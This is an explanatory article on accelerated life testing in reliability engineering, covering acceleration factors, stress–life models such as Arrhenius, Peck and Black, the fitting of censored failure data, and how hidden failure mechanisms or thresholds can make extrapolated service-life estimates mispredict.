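# Accelerated life testing and extrapolation from stress conditions to use conditions

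## What an accelerated test does and what it assumes

Accelerated life testing is a reliability engineering method for estimating how long a product will last without waiting for it to wear out in normal use. Engineers run samples of the product hotter, harder or more often than customers will, record when each fails, and use a mathematical model to convert those failure times into an estimate of life in normal use. Makers of electronics, electrical insulation, batteries, paints and jet-engine parts use some form of it.

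Accelerated tests are needed because reliable products rarely fail in the time available for testing. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a communications satellite, where builders may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. Eight months at normal temperature and voltage would probably produce few failures or none. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls it a paradox that the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failure data needed to demonstrate its reliability. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of failures, so a test in which five units out of ten fail is more informative than one in which two out of a thousand fail. Memory chips in typical use have failure rates of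 a few parts per million per thousand hours. Even at ten parts per million per thousand hours, a thousand chips running for a year would produce, on average, less than 0.1 failures.

Raising the stress produces failures that would not otherwise occur during the test, but it does so under conditions that no customer will impose. Engineers therefore need a way to estimate life in service from those failures.

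### Basic terms

Stress conditions are the raised temperature, voltage, load, humidity or rate of use that engineers apply in a test. Use conditions are those of normal service. An accelerated life test, in the strict sense, is a test run at stress conditions to estimate life at use conditions from the failure times.

A failure mode is the way a failure shows itself, such as an open circuit or a cracked pipe, while a failure mechanism is the physical or chemical process that produces it, such as corrosion or fatigue. The same mode can have more than one mechanism. An open circuit in a chip may come from corrosion or from stress voiding, in which small voids grow until they break a connection. Thomas (2015), in the Sandia National Laboratories report *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, notes that raising a stress sometimes prevents stress voiding when testers meant to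 speed it up. Knowing only that a unit failed open is therefore not enough to determine how a hotter or harsher test affected it.

The acceleration factor is life at use conditions divided by life at stress conditions, for one failure mechanism. If a part lasts 1,000 hours in the test and the factor is 20, the estimate for service is 20,000 hours. In NIST's definition the factor stretches the whole time scale and not only the average. Write F<sub>s</sub>(t) for the fraction of units that have failed by time t under stress, and F<sub>u</sub>(t) for the same fraction in use. Then

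F<sub>u</sub>(t) = F<sub>s</sub>(t / AF),

where AF is the acceleration factor. Early failures, the median and the last survivor all move out by the same multiple. This gives analysts a partial check, because failure times from different stress levels should then form roughly parallel lines on a probability plot. Lines with clearly different slopes are a sign that the stress has done something other than speed up the clock.

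The restriction to one mechanism is easy to overlook, but ignoring it can lead to a large overestimate of service life. Suppose an oven speeds up one mechanism by a factor of 50 and another by a factor of 5. In the oven, a typical unit fails from the first mechanism after 1,000 hours, while the second would take 2,000 hours. The testers see almost only the first mechanism and calculate a service life of 50,000 hours. In service, the typical unit fails from the second mechanism at 10,000 hours.

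A censored observation is a unit whose exact failure time is unknown, usually because the test ended before it failed. Escobar and Meeker reproduce the data from a test of a new mica-based insulation for generators. Its designers intended it for an electrical stress of 120 volts per millimetre, and the testers ran 75 electrodes at five levels from 170 to 220 volts per millimetre for 6,480 hours, about nine months.

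| Stress (V/mm) | Failed by 6,480 hours | Still working (censored) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0 of 15 | 15 |
| 190 | 3 of 15 | 12 |
| 200 | 7 of 15 | 8 |
| 210 | 11 of 15 | 4 |
| 220 | 15 of 15 | 0 |

Of the 75, 39 had not failed, and leaving out these survivors would badly distort the estimate of life. At 200 volts per millimetre, the seven failures came after about 4,050 hours on average, but more than half of the electrodes were still working at 6,480 hours, so typical life at that level must be longer than the test. Statistical methods for such data enter each survivor as "longer than 6,480 hours". The table also shows an awkward pattern common in accelerated tests, in which the level furthest from normal use supplied the most failure times and the nearest supplied none.

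Censoring also occurs when a unit fails before it is first inspected. A weapon component that sits in storage for years may fail long before anyone switches it on, so the inspector knows only that it failed before the inspection. Thomas calls such an observation left-censored. When units are inspected at intervals, the record may show only that a unit failed between two inspections.

### Three ways to accelerate

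The simplest way to save time is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a bearing in a washing machine's agitator. At 8 loads a week, its median life is 12 years, so half of such bearings fail within about 5,000 loads. A laboratory that runs the machine 16 times a day, or 112 loads a week, reaches 5,000 loads in about 45 weeks. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the two rates, 112/8 = 14. The testers do not have to wait for half the bearings to fail, and could get useful information from the early failures alone in a matter of weeks.

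All of this assumes that the number of loads a bearing survives does not depend on how quickly the loads follow one another. Escobar and Meeker regard that as reasonable if each test cycle imitates real use and the machine returns to its steady state, for example by cooling down, before the next cycle begins. At sixteen loads a day, each load and the rest after it must fit into 90 minutes. If the bearing does not cool fully in that time, the number of loads to failure may change. In another bearing test, engineers worried that a different cycling rate would alter how the lubricant spread over the rolling surface. A household machine is also idle for most of the week, and damage that continues while it is idle, such as rust, has 12 years to develop at home but only 10 months in the laboratory. Some photocopier components survive more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test would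 overstate how many copies they last in an office that prints slowly.

The assumption can be doubtful even for a toaster. In a textbook example that Thomas cites, a family uses a toaster twice a day for 20 years, or 14,600 times, and a laboratory can fit those uses into 40 days by running the toaster 365 times a day. That schedule leaves about four minutes for each use, including any cooling, with the test running day and night. Escobar and Meeker use a toaster as their example of a product that needs to cool between cycles.

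Testers usually speed up ageing when a product deteriorates whether or not anyone uses it. Chemical reactions consume the active materials in a stored battery, and they run faster when it is warm. Thomas gives the example of a battery with a storage life of 10 years at 25°C and six months at 55°C, an acceleration factor of 20. Higher humidity can similarly speed up corrosion.

The remaining method is to increase the load itself, through higher voltage, higher pressure, stronger vibration or wider temperature swings. A unit fails when its strength drops below the stress on it, so it fails sooner under higher stress. In another of Thomas's examples, a capacitor that must survive 100 cycles at low voltage might accumulate the same damage in 10 cycles at a higher voltage.

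In practice the three methods overlap. Raising the voltage on insulation can speed up a chemical reaction inside it and also push the stress closer to the limit of its strength. Ultraviolet light on paint does not fit neatly into any of the three, although engineers treat it much like heavier use; some outdoor test sites concentrate sunlight with mirrors to give a specimen "5 suns". Escobar and Meeker warn that when one test variable affects several processes, engineers may not understand the physics well enough to write a model for extrapolating to use conditions.

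### Estimating life and finding weaknesses

Engineers use "accelerated test" for two activities with different aims. *Methods for product accelerated testing* (2023), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives both aims, which are to identify design weaknesses and to provide information on reliability. Its contents list separates qualitative tests from quantitative ones, and the IEC puts tests that compress time and events, such as the bearing test, in a separate quantitative class.

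To estimate life from an accelerated test, engineers must already know which failure modes matter and have some grounds, from theory or long experience, for a model that connects stress to lifetime. They can then estimate a number such as the fraction of units that will fail within ten years. A test that looks for weaknesses requires much less prior knowledge. The engineers overstress a few prototypes until something breaks, find out why, and decide whether to change the design. The highly accelerated life test (HALT), in which they raise the stress in steps until prototypes fail, looks for weaknesses rather than estimating life, despite its name.

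Confusing a product's limits under stress with the way it will fail in use is expensive. Thomas retells a case from the statistician Wayne Nelson in which an engineer overstressed a type of television transformer, discovered a new failure mode, and had the transformer redesigned to remove it. Hundreds of thousands of the old design had already gone into service, and none of them ever failed that way. The test had correctly found a limit of the transformer, but it did not predict failures in ordinary use.

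The opposite mistake is to claim that a product has reached some level of reliability because a handful of prototypes survived extreme stress. Thomas objects that such a claim requires both a distribution of failure times and a relation between stress and life, and that engineers cannot check either from a few survivors at a single stress level. Even when a test does reveal failures, engineers normally change the product in response, so the units tested differ from those sold.

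A qualification test is a fixed test that a product must pass before sale. Makers of integrated circuits use a standard test at high operating temperature, and NASA (2023) points out, in training slides on that standard, that passing does not necessarily demonstrate the lifetime a particular use requires. Whether it does depends on the failure mechanism and the environment in which the circuit will work. Converting a pass into years of use takes the same reasoning as any other accelerated test.

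### The four premises

That reasoning has the same structure whatever the product. Units failed at certain times under stress; therefore units in service will fail at certain later times. For the conclusion to follow, four things have to be true:

1. The mechanism that causes failure at stress conditions is also the one that ends life at use conditions.
2. Engineers know how the speed of that mechanism depends on the stress.
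3. That relation holds over the whole gap between stress conditions and use conditions.
4. The tested units, and the conditions in the laboratory, represent the units and conditions in service.

ASTM's *Standard Guide for Statistical Analysis of Accelerated Service Life Data* (2019, reapproved 2024) has the analyst assume that units fail by the same mechanism under test and use conditions, and describes the validity of this assumption as crucial to the validity of the final estimate. Statistics offers only limited help in checking it, because failure times can fit a model very well even when every failure comes from a process that normal service would never start. Someone has to open and inspect the failed units, and ideally compare them with units that failed in the field.

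The relation between stress and speed may come from physics or from experience. For temperature, engineers most often use the Arrhenius model, a rule from chemistry for how reaction rates rise with heat. The model needs input values, and their origin is sometimes doubtful. Nelson, whom Thomas quotes, observed that many acceleration factors "are company tradition" and that everyone may have forgotten where they came from.

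A relation can be accurate throughout the test range and still be wrong at use conditions. In the insulation test, all the failures occurred between 190 and 220 volts per millimetre, but the engineers wanted to know when the first 1% and 5% of units would fail at 120. They had no failure times near 120 to check their extrapolation against. Escobar and Meeker consider this normal. They say the data can usually reveal only the most serious faults in a model and typically contain nothing useful about faults close to use conditions. Some mechanisms also have a threshold. NIST notes that a mechanism may never cause failure until temperature, for example, passes a certain value. In that case, extending a smooth curve from the test data down to use conditions will predict failures that never happen.

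The requirement that tests be representative is the least mathematical of the four and perhaps the easiest to neglect. Test units often come from a pre-production lot, and Thomas considers it impossible to justify treating them as typical of later production. This matters at Sandia, where experience with weapon components in the field is that unreliability comes mostly from defects caused by uneven production. Test conditions can also be unrepresentative, because a test chamber often holds one steady temperature while the temperature in use varies, sometimes in ways nobody has measured. A test in the heat also cannot detect a defect that appears only in the cold.

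AI evaluations involve the same kind of inference. Testers observe what a model can do or tends to do under conditions they choose, then draw conclusions about its behaviour in deployment, where real users set the tasks. As in accelerated testing, the behaviour must have the same causes in both settings, and the testers must know some relation between the two.

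## The models that convert test time into service time

To convert test hours into service hours, engineers need a formula for how the speed of a failure mechanism depends on stress. They have a standard formula for each common stress, including heat, voltage, temperature swings, humidity and electric current. Most of these formulas contain only one or two constants that matter, which engineers either measure in the test or take from earlier work. A small change in one of those constants can multiply the estimated life several times.

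### The Arrhenius acceleration factor

The Arrhenius model gives the rate of a chemical reaction at absolute temperature T as

rate = γ exp(−E<sub>a</sub>/kT),

where γ is a constant for the material, E<sub>a</sub> is the activation energy and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10<sup>−5</sup> electronvolts per kelvin. Suppose a part fails once the reaction has done a fixed amount of damage. Its life is then inversely proportional to the rate. Dividing life at the use temperature by life at the test temperature cancels both γ and the amount of damage, which leaves

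AF = exp[(E<sub>a</sub>/k) × (1/T<sub>use</sub> − 1/T<sub>test</sub>)].

Since 1/k is about 11,605 kelvin per electronvolt, engineers usually write this as

AF = exp[E<sub>a</sub> × 11605 × (1/T<sub>use</sub> − 1/T<sub>test</sub>)].

Both temperatures must be in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.15. They must also be the temperatures where the failure process takes place. For example, a working chip heats itself, so its metal tracks are hotter than the air in the oven.

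The activation energy is the only unknown in the formula. NIST gives a typical range from 0.3 or 0.4 electronvolts (eV) up to 1.5 or more, depending on the mechanism and the materials. Because the activation energy is in the exponent, doubling it squares the acceleration factor. Between 25°C and 125°C the factor is 133 for 0.5 eV and 17,597 for 1 eV.

Escobar and Meeker consider an adhesive-bonded power element, designed for use at 50°C, that engineers propose to test at 120°C. Experience with the product suggests an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. The temperatures are 323.15 K and 393.15 K, so 11605 × (1/323.15 − 1/393.15) is 6.39. Multiplying 6.39 by the activation energy and taking the exponential gives the acceleration factor.

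| Activation energy (eV) | Exponent | Acceleration factor | Service time represented by 1,000 test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.56 | 12.9 | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 24.5 | 2.8 years |
| 0.6 | 3.84 | 46.4 | 5.3 years |

The same 1,000 hours in the oven could therefore represent anything from a year and a half to more than five years of service, even when the activation energy is known to within ±0.1 eV.

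In a reaction with a single step, the activation energy is the minimum energy the reaction needs in order to occur. Few product failures are that simple. An adhesive may degrade through several chemical steps, some in sequence and some in parallel, each with its own rate and activation energy. When the steps follow one another, the slowest controls the overall rate. If the same step is slowest at every temperature from service to test, the whole process speeds up with heat about as much as that step does, and the Arrhenius formula works. Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that is usually impossible to verify completely, so they think "quasi-activation energy" is a more appropriate name in most accelerated tests. The value measures how strongly the whole process responded to heat, and there may be no single reaction in the product with that energy barrier. If reactions with different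 activation energies compete, no single value will describe the process at all temperatures.

Manufacturers often take the activation energy as given. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations*, from a maker of integrated circuits, uses 0.7 eV to convert a test at 125°C into life at 55°C. The factor is 77, so 1,000 hours in the test count as 77,000 hours in use, or nearly nine years. The company then estimates a failure rate from

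failure rate = χ² / (2 × N × H × AF),

where N is the number of units, H is the hours each one ran, and χ² is a statistical value that depends on the number of failures and the confidence required. If 100 units all survived the 1,000 hours, the formula would give an upper limit of about 120 failures per billion hours, at 60% confidence. The acceleration factor is in the denominator, so if the true factor were half as large, the limit would be twice as high.

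Heat slows some failure mechanisms. One is hot carrier injection, in which fast-moving charges lodge in a transistor's insulating layer and gradually slow the circuit. *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models* (Blish and Durrant, 2000), a review for the chip industry consortium International SEMATECH, gives it a negative activation energy, between −0.1 and −0.2 eV. The review's worked example accelerates the process by cooling the device to −40°C and raising the current.

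### The ten-degree rule

A common shortcut is that life halves for every 10°C rise in temperature. To see what this implies, set the Arrhenius factor to 2 and solve for the activation energy:

E<sub>a</sub> = ln 2 / [11605 × (1/T<sub>1</sub> − 1/T<sub>2</sub>)].

The rule that the reaction rate doubles with every 10°C rise implies an activation energy of 0.55 eV between 25°C and 35°C, but 0.66 eV between 55°C and 65°C, so it does not correspond to any one activation energy. In the Arrhenius model, each further 10°C multiplies the rate by a smaller factor than the last, whereas the rule always doubles it.

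The rule of doubling for every 10°C and the Arrhenius formula give similar results over a small temperature gap, but the difference grows as the gap widens. From 25°C to 125°C, the rule gives ten doublings, a factor of 1,024. The Arrhenius formula gives about 216 with an activation energy of 0.55 eV, the value that agrees with the rule near room temperature. Using the rule over the whole range would therefore overestimate service life almost fivefold.

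Shelf-life testing depends on this kind of conversion. *How the Arrhenius Equation Drives Accelerated Aging Under ASTM F1980* (2025), by the testing laboratory LSO, describes a standard for sterile medical packaging that uses the Arrhenius equation to test shelf-life claims of one, two or five years in weeks. If life halves for every 10°C increase, a package ages eight times as fast at 55°C as in storage at 25°C, and a one-year claim takes six and a half weeks to test.

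### Formulas for other stresses

The table gives the acceleration factor for each main model. The subscripts u and t stand for use and test, and "Arrhenius factor" means the temperature formula above.

| Model | Acceleration factor | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Eyring | (T<sub>t</sub>/T<sub>u</sub>)<sup>m</sup> × Arrhenius factor | Chemical processes, alone or with a second stress |
| Inverse power law | (V<sub>t</sub>/V<sub>u</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, with V the voltage, load or pressure | Insulation, capacitors |
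| Coffin–Manson | (ΔT<sub>t</sub>/ΔT<sub>u</sub>)<sup>q</sup>, with ΔT the temperature swing; counts cycles, not hours | Solder joints, bond wires, engine parts |
| Peck | (RH<sub>t</sub>/RH<sub>u</sub>)<sup>n</sup> × Arrhenius factor, with RH the relative humidity | Corrosion in plastic-packaged chips |
| Black | (J<sub>t</sub>/J<sub>u</sub>)<sup>n</sup> × Arrhenius factor, with J the current density | Electromigration in a chip's metal tracks |

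**Eyring.** Henry Eyring's theory of reaction rates leads to a formula very like the Arrhenius one, with an extra temperature term. Published applications set the term's exponent, m, between 0 and 1, though many engineers leave the term out. Escobar and Meeker compare the two formulas for a failure of the metal in an electronic device, with use at 90°C, a test at 160°C and an activation energy of 1.2 eV. The acceleration factor is 491 with Arrhenius and 586 with Eyring when m = 1. The two authors add that the practical difference is smaller than this 19% gap, because engineers normally estimate the activation energy from the test data, and including the extra term lowers that estimate, which offsets most of the change.

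Eyring's model is more useful for adding a second stress. The rate then gains the factor exp(BS + CS/kT), where S is a function of the second stress, B is the strength of its effect, and C allows that effect to vary with temperature. A model with temperature and one other stress has five constants to estimate, and each further stress adds two. Engineers usually set C to zero, which lets them multiply the acceleration factors for the separate stresses. NIST considers this simplification a good first approximation for most published examples. If S is the logarithm of voltage, the added factor becomes a power of voltage, so the inverse power law belongs to the same family.

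Under the **inverse power law**, life is proportional to V<sup>−n</sup>, where V is the electrical stress. For the mica-based generator insulation described earlier, Escobar and Meeker report an estimate of about 9 for n. With that value, raising the stress from 120 to 170 volts per millimetre shortens life by a factor of (170/120)<sup>9</sup>, or about 23. The factor would be about 11 if n were 7 and 46 if it were 11.

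They also offer a simple physical argument for the formula. Suppose the voltage that a piece of insulation can withstand declines with age as δt<sup>−1/n</sup>, where δ varies from piece to piece. The piece fails when its strength has fallen to the applied voltage V. Setting δt<sup>−1/n</sup> equal to V and solving for time gives t = (δ/V)<sup>n</sup>, which is the inverse power law. The argument doesn't explain why strength should decline in that way.

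**Coffin–Manson.** When equipment warms up and cools down, its materials expand and contract by different amounts, and the repeated strain cracks them. The number of cycles to failure is proportional to (ΔT)<sup>−q</sup>, where ΔT is the temperature change in each cycle. Blish and Durrant give q as 1 to 3 for ductile metals such as solder, 3 to 5 for hard alloys, and 6 to 9 for brittle materials such as silicon. They compare wire bonds (q = 4) in an office, where the temperature changes by 20°C once a day, with the same bonds in a car, where it changes by 80°C four times a day. Each cycle in the car does (80/20)<sup>4</sup> = 256 times as much damage, and there are four times as many cycles, so the bonds wear out about 1,000 times as fast.

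Small swings may do little or no damage, because the material springs back. The modified formula subtracts that elastic part of the swing before raising the rest to the power q. Solder needs a further correction for cycling speed, because at working temperatures it is close enough to its melting point to creep under load. NIST gives a typical correction in which cycles to failure rise with the cube root of the cycling frequency. A joint cycled 24 times a day in the laboratory would then survive nearly three times as many cycles as one cycled daily in service, so a tester who only counted cycles would overestimate the joint's life in service.

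In **Peck's model**, life is proportional to RH<sup>−n</sup> exp(E<sub>a</sub>/kT), where RH is the relative humidity at the surface of the chip, which can be lower than in the surrounding air if the chip is warm. For corrosion of aluminium by chlorides, n is about 2.7 and the activation energy is 0.7 to 0.8 eV. Blish and Durrant compare an office computer, with its chip at 50°C and 10% humidity, with a pressurised test chamber at 130°C and 85%. The chamber's humidity accelerates failure by a factor of 323, its temperature by 210 and a slightly higher voltage by 1.2, which multiply to about 81,400. By this calculation, 100 hours in the chamber represent more than 900 years in the office.

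**Black's equation** models electromigration, in which electrons flowing through a thin metal track push its atoms along. Gaps open where atoms leave, and the track's resistance rises until the circuit fails. Life is proportional to J<sup>−n</sup> exp(E<sub>a</sub>/kT), where J is the current density and T is the absolute temperature. The exponent n is usually 1 or 2, and the activation energy E<sub>a</sub> is 0.5 to 0.9 eV for aluminium and its alloys. A fuller version subtracts from J a threshold current density, below which the track does not fail. Blish and Durrant compare a laptop chip at 80°C with an office chip at 50°C that carries 20% less current density. With n = 2 and an activation energy of 0.8 eV, the laptop's tracks fail about 18 times as fast, mostly because they are hotter.

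A heavy test current warms the track itself. If testers enter the oven temperature in the formula instead of the track's temperature, they attribute the effect of this extra heat to the current and obtain a value well above 2 for n, the exponent on current. This can greatly exaggerate the predicted service life. For a tenfold drop in current, n = 2 lengthens life 100 times and n = 3 lengthens it 1,000 times.

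Terms in a combined formula can also work against each other. In the stress voiding mentioned earlier, metal atoms move to relieve mechanical tension left over from manufacture. Heat makes the atoms more mobile but also relaxes the tension. In Blish and Durrant's example, going from 50°C to 150°C would speed up the process 105 times through mobility alone, but the loss of tension reduces the factor to about 30. With their constants, the process is fastest near 210°C and slows at higher temperatures.

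### Physical theory and past experience

The temperature term has the best theoretical support. Svante Arrhenius found his formula by experiment in the late 1800s, and Eyring's later theory, based on chemistry and quantum mechanics, explained why it worked. But the theory describes a chemical reaction, and engineers apply the formula to whole products, often relying as much on their record with similar products as on the chemistry. Escobar and Meeker quote Nelson's view that in some applications, such as motor insulation, when the formula and the data disagree "the data are suspect rather than the relationship".

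The other formulas rely more on having fit past data. Escobar and Meeker class the inverse power law as empirical, used because engineers have found that it often describes their data. The Coffin–Manson formula began as an empirical description of failures in the hot section of jet engines. Peck's humidity term is also a fitted power, although a rival term comes from a simple model of corrosion. Black's formula combines an Arrhenius term for temperature with a current exponent. Blish and Durrant connect the exponent to the stage of damage that takes up most of the life, with a value of about 2 when that stage is void formation and 1 when it is void growth.

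Theoretical and empirical formulas are not sharply distinct. NIST notes that successful empirical formulas often turn out to approximate a more complicated physical model worked out later. But a formula justified by past fit is reliable only over the range of conditions in which it was tested, and for humidity that range is narrow. Blish and Durrant found no consensus on the humidity term because there were few data below 85%, and they called the choice of model "largely personal preference". The choice greatly affects the result. Between 85% and 10% humidity, Peck's formula gives an acceleration factor of 323, while an exponential formula that did better in one comparison gives between about 8,000 and 77,000, depending on its constant.

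Physical theory does not always settle the choice of model either. Blish and Durrant describe two theories of how the thin oxide layer in a transistor breaks down. In one, the electric field E weakens chemical bonds, and life is proportional to exp(−γE). In the other, current leaking through the oxide does the damage, and life is proportional to exp(G/E). With typical constants, the two theories predict nearly the same sensitivity to the field at about 11 megavolts per centimetre, so tests near that field would hardly distinguish them. But if the field falls from 8 to 4 megavolts per centimetre, the first predicts that life increases by a factor of about 160,000, and the second by a factor of about 10<sup>19</sup>. Long tests at low fields favoured the first theory.

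### Fitting a model to test data

The formulas so far give a single lifetime, but identical parts in the same oven fail at different times. Pascual, Meeker and Escobar (2006), in *Accelerated Life Test Models and Data Analysis*, describe the usual model as a distribution of lifetimes at a fixed stress combined with a relation between that distribution's parameters and the stress.

A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of lifetime follows the familiar bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The fraction of units that have failed by time t is

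F(t) = Φ[(ln t − μ)/σ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For temperature, the Arrhenius model becomes a straight line,

μ = a + E<sub>a</sub> × 11605/T,

and σ is the same at every temperature. Heat thus shifts the bell curve along the logarithmic time axis without changing its width. A shift on a logarithmic scale is a multiplication on an ordinary one, which is why one acceleration factor can apply to early and late failures alike.

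The main alternative is the Weibull distribution, F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)<sup>β</sup>]. Stress changes η, the time by which 63% of units have failed, but not the shape parameter β. The Weibull is justified in theory when a product fails at the first of many possible weak points. A small test often provides too little data to choose between the two distributions. NIST fitted both to a test of 20 units with 10 failures, and they fitted almost equally well.

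Escobar and Meeker illustrate the method with an electronic device they call Device-A. Engineers wanted to know whether it would meet its failure-rate target through 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10°C.

| Temperature | 11605/T | Failed | Still working (censored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 40.99 | 0 of 30 | 30 |
| 40°C | 37.06 | 10 of 100 | 90 |
| 60°C | 34.83 | 9 of 20 | 11 |
| 80°C | 32.86 | 14 of 15 | 1 |

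Analysts usually estimate the three unknowns, a, E<sub>a</sub> and σ, by maximum likelihood, in which a computer searches for the values that make the observed results most probable. A unit that failed at a known time contributes the probability density at that time. A unit still working when its test ended at time c contributes 1 − F(c), the probability of lasting at least that long. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of the contributions of all 165 units. Analysts can also treat a unit that failed from some other mechanism as censored at the moment it failed, since it had survived the mechanism under study until then.

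Most of the Device-A units survived the test. Leaving the survivors out of the analysis would barely change estimated life at 80°C, where only one unit survived, but would sharply reduce it at 40°C, where 90 survived. The line relating life to temperature would then be too flat, so the estimated activation energy would be too low and the predicted life at 10°C too short.

The 30 survivors at 10°C provide a weaker check. If a model implied that 10% of units would fail there by the end of the test, the chance of seeing no failures among 30 would be about 4%, so the result counts heavily against that model. The chance would be 74% if the model implied 1% failures, and 97% if it implied 0.1%. The survivors therefore help exclude a very pessimistic model but do little to distinguish a good device from an excellent one. ReliaSoft's *Parameter Estimation*, a manual from a maker of reliability software,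 notes that an analyst cannot plot a stress level with no failures but would be wrong to discard it.

Statistical software now makes the fit routine. JMP's *Example of an Arrhenius Accelerated Failure Lognormal Model* (2026) takes users through it in about two dozen steps, ending with estimates of survival at 10°C after 10,000 and 30,000 hours. Because the calculation is easy, users can overlook how far it extrapolates. For Device-A, the temperatures that produced failures span 4.2 units on the 11605/T scale, and the use temperature is another 3.9 units beyond them.

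In a worked example from NIST, testers ran 100 components at 85°C, 50 at 105°C and 25 at 125°C for up to 1,000 hours, and recorded 5, 35 and 24 failures. The aim was to predict the fraction that would fail within 100,000 hours at 25°C. An analyst can draw a line through each group's failures on a probability plot and then fit the Arrhenius line to the medians, or fit all the data at once by maximum likelihood.

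| | Graphical method | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Activation energy (eV) | 0.808 | 0.863 |
| Spread, σ | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Predicted to fail by 100,000 hours at 25°C | 1.4% | 0.3% |

One set of constants gives nearly five times as many predicted failures as the other, although the two sets look similar. The standard error of the activation energy is 0.076 eV, so a 95% range for the acceleration factor between 25°C and 125°C runs from roughly 1,100 to 20,000, even if the model is exactly right.

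NIST also tested the model's assumptions by fitting each temperature separately, using six constants instead of three. If the assumptions held, the fit would improve by at least as much as it did 36% of the time by chance, so the data gave no reason to reject either the Arrhenius line or the constant spread between 85°C and 125°C. The data included no failures at 25°C, so the test could not check the assumptions at that temperature.

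The assumption of constant spread matters most for early failures, which are usually what a manufacturer cares about. Suppose σ is 0.5 in the test but 1.0 in service, and median life is 20 times longer in service. The time by which the first 1% fail is then only about 6 times longer, so applying the factor of 20 to early failures would greatly overstate how long the product lasts before they occur. Some models drop the assumption. *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (Konar, Jat and colleagues, 2026) lets both Weibull parameters vary with temperature and voltage. Such models require estimating more constants from the same few failures. Escobar and Meeker nevertheless prefer a changing spread for fatigue tests on a superalloy, a heat-resistant metal, although the evidence for it in those data was weak. Lifetimes in fatigue tests typically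 vary more at low stress, and a constant spread could make the metal look safer there than it is.

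## Why a model that fits the test data can still mispredict

Test data can fit an Arrhenius line closely and still give a predicted service life several times too long. One cause is a second failure mechanism that is less sensitive to temperature than the one that causes most failures in the oven.

### A slow mechanism hidden by a fast one

Suppose engineers test a component at 125°C, but it will operate at 55°C in use. Mechanism A has an activation energy of 1.0 eV and a median life of 1,000 hours in the test. For mechanism B, the values are 0.3 eV and 10,000 hours. For these two temperatures, 11605 × (1/328.15 − 1/398.15) is 6.22, so the acceleration factor is exp(6.22), or about 500, for A and exp(0.3 × 6.22), or about 6.5, for B.

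| Temperature | Median life if only A operated | Median life if only B operated |
|---|---|---|
| 125°C | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| 105°C | 4,700 hours | 15,900 hours |
| 85°C | 25,900 hours | 26,600 hours |
| 55°C | 501,000 hours (57 years) | 64,600 hours (7.4 years) |

If the engineers stop the test at 2,000 hours, they will almost certainly see only failures from A, and they will predict a median life of 57 years. In service, the typical component fails from B after about seven years.

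A longer test at 125°C would not help much, because A almost always destroys a unit before B can. If the two mechanisms act independently and each has lognormal failure times with σ = 0.5, fewer than one unit in 1,000 would fail from B first. At 105°C about one in 24 would, so engineers who ran a few dozen units to failure there and opened every one would have a fair chance of finding B. Below about 85°C, B becomes the more common cause of failure, but a typical unit would take more than two years to fail.

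Engineers can also ask which failure mechanisms the test could have missed. A mechanism with a median life of 10,000 hours at 125°C would cause half the parts to fail within ten years at 55°C if its activation energy were below about 0.35 eV, which is at the low end of NIST's typical range. Mechanisms that slow down with heat, such as hot carrier injection, cause failure even sooner at 55°C than at 125°C. With an activation energy of −0.1 eV, a part that would last 10,000 hours at 125°C would last only about 5,400 hours at 55°C.

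### Failures that begin above a threshold

High stress can also trigger failure mechanisms that do not operate under use conditions. A plastic may soften above a certain temperature, or a part may start to generate heat faster than it can lose it. Escobar and Meeker describe a mylar-polyurethane insulation for electromagnets, which engineers tested at five levels from 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre for use at about 50. The four lower levels followed the inverse power law fairly well. A new failure mode appeared at the highest level, and insulation engineers attributed it to a build-up of heat that had not mattered at the lower levels. Escobar and Meeker left the highest level out of their fit.

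Whether such extra failures make the prediction cautious depends on how the engineers obtain the activation energy. Suppose a component has one failure mechanism that matters in service, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV and a median life of 4,000 hours at 105°C. Its median life at 125°C should then be about 1,360 hours, but a plastic part softens at 115°C, so units tested at that higher temperature last only 500 hours.

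| Method | Median life at 55°C |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 12 years |
| Use the 125°C result alone and assume 0.7 eV | 4.4 years |
| Estimate the activation energy from both ovens | 250 years |

The premature failures shorten the predicted life if the activation energy is assumed, but fitting it to the data has the opposite effect. The failures then make life appear to fall very steeply as temperature rises, so extrapolating down to 55°C greatly overestimates life. The fitted activation energy would be 1.35 eV, which would not look suspicious by itself because it is within NIST's typical range. A third oven at 85°C could expose the error if the test ran long enough to produce failures there.

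Analysts who know about a threshold can build it into the model. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Modeling of Single-Sided Aluminized Polyimide Films during Storage*, join two temperature formulas for a film whose corrosion speeds up with heat to about 60°C and then slows. A more general method is to replace the straight line with several joined segments. *Optimal Accelerated Life Testing Sampling Plan Design* (2026) compares a single line with joined segments on simulated failures and finds that the segments follow a curve that the line misses. Neither method can locate a threshold between the lowest test temperature and the service temperature without data from that range.

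### Two reactions that add to the same damage

Mechanisms A and B each caused separate failures, but two reactions can also contribute to the same damage, for example by weakening the same adhesive. Escobar and Meeker write the total damage as a sum of two terms, each with its own Arrhenius factor. Heat speeds up the two reactions by different amounts, so it changes the shape of the damage curve as well as how fast damage accumulates. As a result, no single acceleration factor converts test time into service time.

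The reason is easiest to see when the two reactions simply add their rates, r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>. On a plot of the logarithm of the rate against 1/T, each reaction gives a straight line, but their sum gives a curve. At any temperature, the apparent activation energy is the average of the two real ones, weighted by each reaction's share of the total rate:

E<sub>apparent</sub> = (E<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + E<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub>) / (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>).

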